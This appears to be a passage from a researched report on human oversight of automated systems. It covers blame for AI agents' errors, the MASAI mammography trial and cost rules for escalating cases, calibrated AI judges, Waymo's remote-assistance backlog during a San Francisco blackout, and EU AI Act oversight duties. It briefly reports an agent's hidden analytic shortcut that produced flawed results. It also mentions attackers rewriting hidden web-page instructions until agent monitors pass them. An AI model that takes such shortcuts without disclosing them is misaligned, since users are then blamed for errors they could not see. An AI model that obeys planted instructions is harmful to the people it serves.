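Passi and Singh warn that users may take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks before taking consequential actions and users can stop it. But a biologist who received only the figures from the light experiment would have had no reason to intervene, and could have published the flawed analysis under their own name.

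Builders could fairly argue that users should be responsible for specifying the method, because builders can't know every profession's standards and only the laboratory could have told the agent to average each fly separately. They could add that many users switch off the safeguards they are given. But builders are still responsible if their product hides what the agent did. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Users can't add this feature to a closed product themselves.

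A senior scientist who answers for a student's analysis can question the student and decide how much checking the work needs. An employee who has to supervise agents on top of a full workload may be unable to do either. Organisations that deploy agents might argue that professionals have always answered for work they delegate, but this difference weakens the argument. They could also argue that thorough checks would cost more than the agents save. They may be right to accept some errors in work that is easy to correct, but they have then chosen the risk and should answer for the errors.

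The fieldwork gives stronger support to the claim that oversight is difficult than to the claim about blame. The laboratory's researchers had the time, expertise and records to find the shortcut, and none of the episodes describes anyone blaming a user. The warning is more relevant to workplaces where people lack those resources. Passi and Singh want deployers to secure access to logs and the right to an independent investigation before adopting an agent. Otherwise, the vendor may hold the only record that could show whether the user had a chance to prevent a failure.

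## Using an AI risk score to assign second readers in breast cancer screening

A service that handles thousands of cases a week needs a rule for deciding which ones get extra human attention. Researchers in Sweden tested such a rule in a trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast cancer screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), as European guidelines recommend. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram first, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

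### How the score determined who read a mammogram

The AI system, Transpara, scores each examination's risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and is meant to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes what happened at each score.

| Score | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---:|---|
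| 1–7 | 1 | The score |
| 8–9 | 1 | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 2 | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| Top 1% or so | 2 | The same, plus a flag for extra high risk |

Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They read each examination before switching on the marks, but they could see the score from the start.

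Lång and colleagues deliberately chose a design close to the opposite of blind review, because they wanted to use the bias that the score would introduce. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. In both groups, the second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, that kept the AI's results from the two radiologists. A high AI score sent the examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had been worried.

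If Transpara failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination. This happened for 306 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

### Cancers found, false alarms and workload

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the screening results for the whole trial.

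| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled but no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had a 29% higher cancer detection rate (95% interval 9% to 51%) and almost the same rate of false alarms. It also needed 44% fewer readings. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that would save about 970 hours, although the trial didn't measure how much time radiologists spent.

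The score worked well as a way of finding the examinations that needed attention. Lång and colleagues break down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers detected | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 306 | 5 | 0 | – |

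The women with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, had 85% of the detected cancers. Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the top group, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. The analysis came too early to show how many of the other 301 had cancer.

The trial can't separate the effect of the escalation rule from the effect of the scores and marks, because the AI group received all of them. Radiologists may have missed some cancers by reading most examinations only once, while the marks helped them find others. Nobody ran Transpara on the control group's images, so the groups can't be compared score by score.

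### Why cancers that appear between screenings matter most

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer cancers. When a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, nobody learns of the mistake that day. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), which raises the detection rate without helping anyone.

The main measure of missed cases was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years if the woman has no further screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes them as more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening.

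Some interval cancers grow quickly after a screening that showed nothing, so not every interval cancer is a reading error. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Randomisation deals with the unavoidable cancers because they should be about equally common in both groups.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 cases. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the researchers' preset standard for accepting AI-supported reading, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer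 screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the 12% difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading doesn't miss many more cancers than two radiologists do, but it doesn't show that AI-supported reading misses fewer.

Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening detected. It was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of about 420) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of about 355). The groups were randomized and nearly equal in size, so they should have had about the same total number of cancers. Radiologists in the AI group detected 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Unless this difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light during the follow-up if screening had missed them.

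Of the 76 cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers sometimes never do. Finding the 76 early may have helped the women, or some may have been overdiagnosed. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, the trial's published analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### When a human review is worth its cost

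MASAI's designers assigned second readers only to exams with a risk score of 10, where they expected most of the cancers to be. A more general rule is to compare the resources a review takes with the loss it is likely to prevent.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a review, and *k* the catch rate, which is the probability that the reviewer corrects an error that is there. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is the cost of the review plus the loss from errors that the reviewer misses, *c* + *p*(1 − *k*)*L*. The review is worthwhile if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

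*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs the insurer £2, a misfiled letter costs £500, and clerks catch 60% of errors. The insurer should send a letter to a clerk if the probability of an error is above

2 / (0.6 × 500) = 0.67%

At an error probability of 1%, not reviewing the letter costs £5 on average, and reviewing it costs £4 (£2 for the review and £2 for missed errors). At 0.5%, not reviewing it costs £2.50 and reviewing it costs £3.

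*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for data that software reads from documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every item. With the review cost fixed at £2, the threshold varies widely:

| Catch rate | Error costs £50 | Error costs £500 | Error costs £5,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
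| 60% | 6.7% | 0.67% | 0.067% |
| 13.6% | 29% | 2.9% | 0.29% |

The bottom row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. When reviewers perform that badly, fewer cases justify a review, even though more errors then go uncorrected. The money may be better spent on improving the reviews. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-aid payments, varied both the AI's rate of detecting errors and the reviewers' rate of correcting them. When either rate fell from 80% to 60%, the same number of jurisdictions, 17, met their target for payment errors if reviewers relied on the AI's flags alone.

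The threshold can also depend on the AI's result. Wrongly clearing a woman with cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a "no cancer" result should go to a second reader at a lower probability of error than a positive result. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the same point about environmental warnings, where calling a dangerous day safe is worse than a false alarm.

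The simple rule leaves out some costs. If clerks wrongly change 0.5% of correct labels, each review of a correctly labelled letter causes an average of £2.50 in new errors, which is more than the clerk's time costs. The threshold then rises from 0.67% to about 1.5%. Reviews also delay other work, so *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the extra waiting time in the cost of a reviewer's attention. If a review delays other letters at a cost of £3, its full cost is £5 and the threshold is 1.7%. Claude Code's rule of bringing in the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, doesn't account for any of these costs.

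In MASAI, radiologists detected cancer in 4.7 of every 1,000 women with scores of 8 or 9, close to the 5.0 in the control group, where every woman had a second reader. Under the rule, if a second reader was worthwhile for the average woman in the control group, it was probably worthwhile for women who scored 8 or 9, unless the first radiologist could already see from the marks what a second would have found. Giving them all a second reader would have reduced the saving in readings from 44% to about 37%.

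### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The cost rule works only if the system is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often errors occur. For example, about 1% of the letters that a calibrated system gives a 1% chance of error are wrong.

If the insurer's system estimates a 0.1% chance of error for a group of letters when 2% are actually wrong, the rule releases them all without review. Each letter then costs £10 on average instead of the £6 it would have cost with review, which adds £40,000 across 10,000 letters. If the system instead estimates 2% when the true rate is 0.1%, the insurer wastes £1.70 per letter on unnecessary reviews. The British consultation tool CAT gave near-certain token probabilities even for wrong answers, so this rule would have released almost all of its output.

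Calibration is different from the ability to rank cases by risk. Transpara's scores rank women well, but they aren't probabilities of cancer. Radiologists detected cancer in 7.2% of women with a score of 10, 0.5% of those with 8 or 9, and 0.02% of those with 1 to 7. A hospital could use these rates as rough probabilities, though they leave out cancers that the radiologists missed. Conversely, a system that gave every letter the same 1% chance of error could be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which letters to review.

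Risk scores may be distributed differently in a new population than in the one used to set the scale. Each Transpara score was meant to cover about a tenth of examinations, but in the AI group's first results, 21% of women scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. If the trial's planners had expected a tenth of examinations to need a second reader, they would have hired too many radiologists. To find the top 1%, they chose a cut-off based on scores in their own screening population, and it selected 1.2%.

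*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends checking calibration before choosing a threshold. The insurer could group letters by their stated probability and have clerks check a random sample from each group without seeing the system's labels. By the rule of three, the clerks would need to find no errors in about 450 letters to conclude that a group's error rate was below 0.67%. They also need to check the probability for the decision they are making. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a model can have well-calibrated probabilities for single tokens without having a well-calibrated probability for the whole document.

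### An AI judge that passes on uncertain cases

Developers can also set a threshold by counting errors directly, without assuming that the system's confidence is calibrated. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this in *Trust or Escalate* for AI judges, models that compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. A judge decides a comparison only if its confidence meets the threshold, and otherwise passes it to a stronger model. If no model meets its threshold, the system leaves the comparison undecided, and a person could take over.

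To set the threshold, developers collect comparisons that people have already judged (usually 500 in these experiments) and record the AI judge's choice and confidence for each. They start with a very high threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons it would decide, and calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds the limit, then use the previous threshold.

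Suppose the limit is 10% and the developers use a 90% upper bound. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 comparisons and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, it decides 250 and disagrees on 20, or 8%. That is under the limit, but the upper bound is almost 11%, so the developers keep the higher threshold.

The user chooses the highest acceptable disagreement rate, *α*, and the acceptable chance that the procedure fails, *δ*. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen threshold satisfies:

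P(judge agrees with people | judge decides) ≥ 1 − *α*

If both are set to 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that the judge will agree with people on at least 90% of the comparisons it decides. When several models are used in sequence, the procedure divides *δ* among them so that the guarantee covers the whole chain.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target in 91% of runs while deciding 63% of the comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to decide every comparison. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, with no margin for chance, it met the target in only 54% of runs.

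The guarantee assumes that the labelled comparisons and the later ones are independent random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues found that the method still worked when they set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, but this is a fairly mild change. Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this assumption often fails when a judge chooses among many answers. With one model, the share of threshold pairs in the wrong order rose from 14% with five answers to 34% with 20. They reduced the problem by having the judge shortlist answers first.

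The guarantee holds even when confidence estimates are poor, but the judge can then decide fewer cases. In one test, GPT-4's stated probabilities differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to 9.5 points by having the model imitate several people, based on examples of their past choices, and averaging the results.

A strict error limit can mean that the judge decides very few cases. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, used a related method to check factual answers. With a 5% error limit, their judges decided at most 21% of cases on any test, and often none. The judges were small models, and stronger ones would probably decide more, but the insurer's 0.67% threshold is also far stricter.

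The guarantee applies to the average of the cases the judge decides and does not cover how well people handle the rest. Those cases are also harder for people. On comparisons the AI judges left undecided, an average of 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority answer, compared with 90.2% on comparisons the judges decided. An organisation that measures its reviewers' catch rate on ordinary cases may therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch in escalated cases.

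### How far the trial's result carries over

Every mammogram in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial didn't test whether AI can clear women by itself. Leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have saved radiologists another 30,464 readings among the first 39,996 women, but screening would have missed six more of the 244 cancers. At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours finding each of those six. They also had information that the AI lacked. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom they recalled, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump.

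No clerk reads the letters that the insurer's system files without escalating. Sending only doubtful letters to a clerk is therefore riskier than sending only doubtful mammograms to a second reader, because every mammogram still has a first reader.

The task also stayed much the same throughout the trial. Sixteen radiologists at one centre looked for one disease on images from one type of machine, using one version of Transpara. Lång and colleagues warn that results will vary with the equipment, the software and the experience of the radiologists. A coding agent, by contrast, may get a new model and a new kind of task in the same week. Agent monitors also face people who are trying to evade them, which the screening software did not. People who hide instructions in web pages can keep rewriting them until a monitor lets them through.

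Finally, the researchers could later find out which women had cancer from biopsies, patient records and a regional cancer registry. Such records rarely exist for an AI agent's mistakes. A misfiled letter may lead to a complaint, but a fact missing from an asylum summary may never be noticed, and a company could still be unaware after two years that an agent had copied its data.

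## Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, employs remote staff to answer requests for guidance from its driverless cars. A car may be blocking a road while it waits for an answer, so delays can be disruptive. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and the cars sent more requests than the staff could promptly answer. Some cars were stopped at intersections while emergency crews tried to get past.

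### How a car asks for help

In a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating the industry, Waymo described how its remote staff work. The car's software does all the driving. When it encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of staff trained for that kind of question. Someone replies, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

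The staff can't steer or brake, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

The software doesn't always reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The staff also don't watch cars that haven't requested help, so they can correct only situations the software flags as doubtful.

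About 70 of Waymo's remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Half of the remote staff work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage. It told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, but it would not disclose how many requests the cars make. None of the seven companies Markey asked would disclose how often remote staff step in.

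Waymo's cars depend more on the staff at a dark traffic signal. The software treats the intersection as a four-way stop, but it may send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, that cars wait until someone has dealt with the request. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a gate, and the request works like an approval prompt.

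### What happened on 20 December

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo's cars had little trouble with them for the first few hours and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

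Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo blocking traffic, according to the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They had to move it before other fire engines could get in. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. An hour later, it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to a Chronicle story reprinted in Mass Transit (2026).

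Confirmation requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm. Remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the company's emergency services hotline at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, a building was on fire near Grant Avenue. The first fire crew arrived at 5:36 pm, but a Waymo blocked another crew. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the car. At 5:53 pm, a dispatcher who had called the hotline was still on hold.

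Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, nearly an hour after the surge began. It directed its cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back to the depots in waves. At 8:24 pm, the co-chief executive told the mayor that every car had pulled over or was on its way back. Service resumed the next day in most of the city.

Waymo's representatives explained at a city hearing in March 2026 why the company had not stopped sooner, The Voice of San Francisco reported. They said its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. They also said the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

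Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car met the CPUC's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, though some reports of the hearing describe the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

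These figures don't isolate the effect of the confirmation requests. Waymo says some stops were due to heavy traffic or other drivers. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It says its staff were too busy to record many others. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes.

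Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In an earlier incident on 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### How a short surge becomes a long delay

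Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each minute, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog can form. If 50 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can clear 100 a minute. If 250 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 150 a minute.

In general, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff clear *s*, then after *t* minutes:

requests waiting = (*a* − *s*) × *t*

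wait for the newest request = (*a* − *s*) × *t* / *s*

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 150 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 750 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1,500 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 3,000 | 30 minutes |

Delays continue after the surge ends. If the surge lasts ten minutes and requests then return to a normal 60 a minute, the staff have spare capacity for only 40 a minute, so they need about another 37 minutes to clear the 1,500 requests that are waiting.

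Adding staff late also helps less than one might expect. If the surge continues and 75 more people start work after 20 minutes, the 125 staff can clear 250 requests a minute, which only matches the number coming in. The backlog stays at 3,000, and each new request waits 12 minutes.

A real backlog can't exceed the number of cars, because a waiting car doesn't send a second request. With 829 cars and 50 staff, the longest wait would be about eight minutes, but by then every car would be stopped. Each car the staff released might soon reach another dark signal and rejoin the queue.

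Some members of the city's Board of Supervisors objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, but distance probably had little to do with the delays. Waymo's median one-way signal time is 0.25 seconds for staff abroad and 0.15 seconds for staff in the United States, a negligible difference when a car waits for minutes. These figures don't show whether people without American driving licences give worse advice.

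### Why staffing for the average fails

On an ordinary day, 50 staff would seem more than enough. Suppose each of 3,000 cars independently has a 2% chance of requesting help in any given minute. The average is 60 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 8 (the square root of 3,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). The number of requests would exceed 100 in fewer than one minute in a million. A manager with years of such records could reasonably conclude that the team would almost never fall behind.

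The calculation fails when the requests have a shared cause. A blackout presents the same problem to every car in the area, so many of them request help at once. Records from ordinary days contain almost no information about such surges, because the cars' problems on those days were unrelated. An earthquake, a flood or a faulty software update could have the same effect as a blackout.

Hiring enough staff for the peak would be expensive. Handling 250 requests a minute takes 125 people, who would be busy only 24% of the time at 60 requests a minute. A company can share staff between cities, which works well if the cities have surges at different times. But if all the cities share one queue, a blackout in San Francisco also delays answers to cars in Phoenix.

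A backlog of confirmation requests stops the work itself, which in this case meant cars stopped in traffic. Most of the monitoring alerts described earlier concern finished work, so a backlog of them delays a correction.

### Designing for a surge

The most important safeguard is a safe state that the system can reach without an answer from a human. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the staff. But it attributes the delays on 20 December to a backlog, and a fallback that responds only to a lost connection doesn't help when the connection works and the answer is late.

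A time limit would cover both problems. For example, a car that had waited 60 seconds at a dark signal could cross when the way was clear, or pull over nearby. Staff could still intervene, but the car would no longer need their approval to act. If Waymo isn't confident that the car can cross safely alone, it should keep the car away from dark signals once staff are overloaded.

The second choice is which requests to answer first. In the example, a car that stops in front of an ambulance ten minutes into the surge would wait 15 minutes if staff took requests in order, but about a second if its request went to the front. The car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance a street away, so a dispatcher needs a way to raise its priority, which requires someone to answer the hotline. Smith, a legal scholar, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests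 can compound delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some of the stranded cars were blocking other Waymos, so staff may have to free particular cars first, and a system that treats each car separately could easily miss this.

Cars can also send fewer requests when the company already has the information they need. Once staff know that a district has no power, they can notify every car there at once. In the example, the blackout causes 190 of the 250 requests a minute. If marking the district removed 80% of those, 98 requests a minute would remain, just within what 50 staff can handle. Under the cost rule for escalation, requests become harder to justify as the queue grows, so a check that is worthwhile at noon may not be at 5 pm.

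William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been able to act without the extra human check. The 7,000 crossings partly support this view, but a person had confirmed some of them, so they don't show that every crossing would have been safe without confirmation. Also, if a single instruction to a whole district is wrong, every car that follows it makes the same mistake.

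Finally, the company needs a rule for when to act on the whole fleet, because each request can look routine even when the total is more than staff can handle. In the example, a rule to act when the expected wait reached three minutes would take effect two minutes into the surge, with 300 requests waiting. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars, bring in more staff or move work to another centre if needed. Refusing new rides is a good first step because the company can easily reverse it if the surge is brief.

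### When stopping does harm

Stopping is safe only if the stopped system isn't in anyone's way. If the insurer halts its pipeline, customers get their answers late. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. A car that stops in an intersection blocks everyone who needs to cross, and the harm depends on information the car may not have, such as where the nearest fire is.

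A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He says regulators should arguably classify a car as less than fully self-driving if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, because it still relies on a person to get it out of trouble.

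If Waymo had ordered all its cars to stop immediately at 5 pm, it could have left hundreds of obstacles on the streets. It had to get the cars out of traffic, and some of its depots had no power. The city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension ended new rides, but cars were still on the road, and those heading back had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. An emergency plan therefore needs parking places away from main routes, an order in which to move the cars, and people ready to collect any that can't move.

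Such a plan must also work when communications fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. If the cars had lost all contact, neither additional remote staff nor an order to the fleet could have reached them.

### What Waymo changed and what its critics want

Waymo told the CPUC in January that it had introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there ask less often. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at the March hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. These changes address the causes of the December backlog, but an alert helps only if the person who receives it can quickly restrict the fleet.

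Waymo did not say at the hearing how many staff it had added for emergencies. It also would not commit to connecting its software to the city's emergency "avoid the area" messages. The city had sent two such messages about the Grant Avenue fire. Supervisor Myrna Melgar judged Waymo's support adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters article carried by Insurance Journal. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for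 a catastrophic failure. Both experts want companies to need extra permits once their fleets grow beyond a certain size.

Waymo replied to the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety issue that needed new rules in the commission's current proceeding, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already made improvements. Its reported safety record also counts in its favour, with 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. But that figure, like the staffing records, comes almost entirely from ordinary days. Koopman and Cummings are concerned with rare events that affect the whole fleet, and the performance of 829 cars in one blackout gives little assurance about how several thousand would perform in an earthquake.

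Outsiders also need data to judge whether the changes work. Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later voluntarily disclosed the number of stops, but not where each occurred or how long it lasted. The city wants those details to plan for emergencies and rehearse responses with the companies.

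### California's new rules and the freeway ban

California tightened its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised cars. A company whose cars wait indefinitely for confirmation would struggle to clear an area during a blackout, so the two-minute rule pressures it to build a better fallback.

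The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also gained the power to limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. In 2023, regulators had revoked the permit of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A narrower restriction disrupts the company and its passengers less than revoking a permit, which makes it easier for a regulator to act before someone is hurt.

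In May 2026, several Waymos drove into sections of freeway closed for construction. The company paused its freeway service and was starting to bring it back by late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

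The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering work zones despite earlier restrictions and corrections (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had been using freeways in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

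The ban is an intervention from outside the company, and it covers a whole category of driving where the cars had repeatedly failed. It came six days after the Highway 101 incident, too late to protect the workers there, but it doesn't depend on remote staff noticing each mistake. Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work before the restriction ends, so the company no longer decides on its own when the problem is solved.

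During the December blackout, cars waited when they could probably have kept going, whereas in the freeway incidents they kept going in work zones where they should have stopped. Reducing how often cars request help makes the first error less common but can make the second more common, so Waymo needs to test for both whenever it changes the conditions that trigger a request.

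## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in many fields, requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk. Unlike California's robotaxi rules, it sets no response times. Lawmakers postponed the oversight requirement in July 2026, so it won't apply until December 2027.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 sets out the human oversight duty, which falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks,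 autonomy and context of use.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state", a condition that a driverless car might not meet if it stopped in front of a fire engine.

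Article 14 also mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it. Someone can know about the bias and still follow a bad recommendation, so a provider might comply by showing a warning that changes no decisions. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers can also argue about how much they must do.

### Why the law doesn't require approval of each output

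The Act's human oversight provisions do not require a person to approve every output. They provide for reversing an output, which people can do only after the system has produced it, and for a stop button, which is mainly useful for a system that runs by itself.

The Act explicitly requires human approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from camera footage. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Article 14 imposes this rule "in addition" to the general measures, and it would add much less if those measures already required someone to confirm each output. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

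The general duty can still lead providers to add approval steps where the risk is high. For example, a provider might conclude that an official should confirm any decision to withdraw a benefit before it takes effect. The law leaves providers to work out which outputs need approval, and authorities can disagree with them.

### Staff, logs and monitoring after sale

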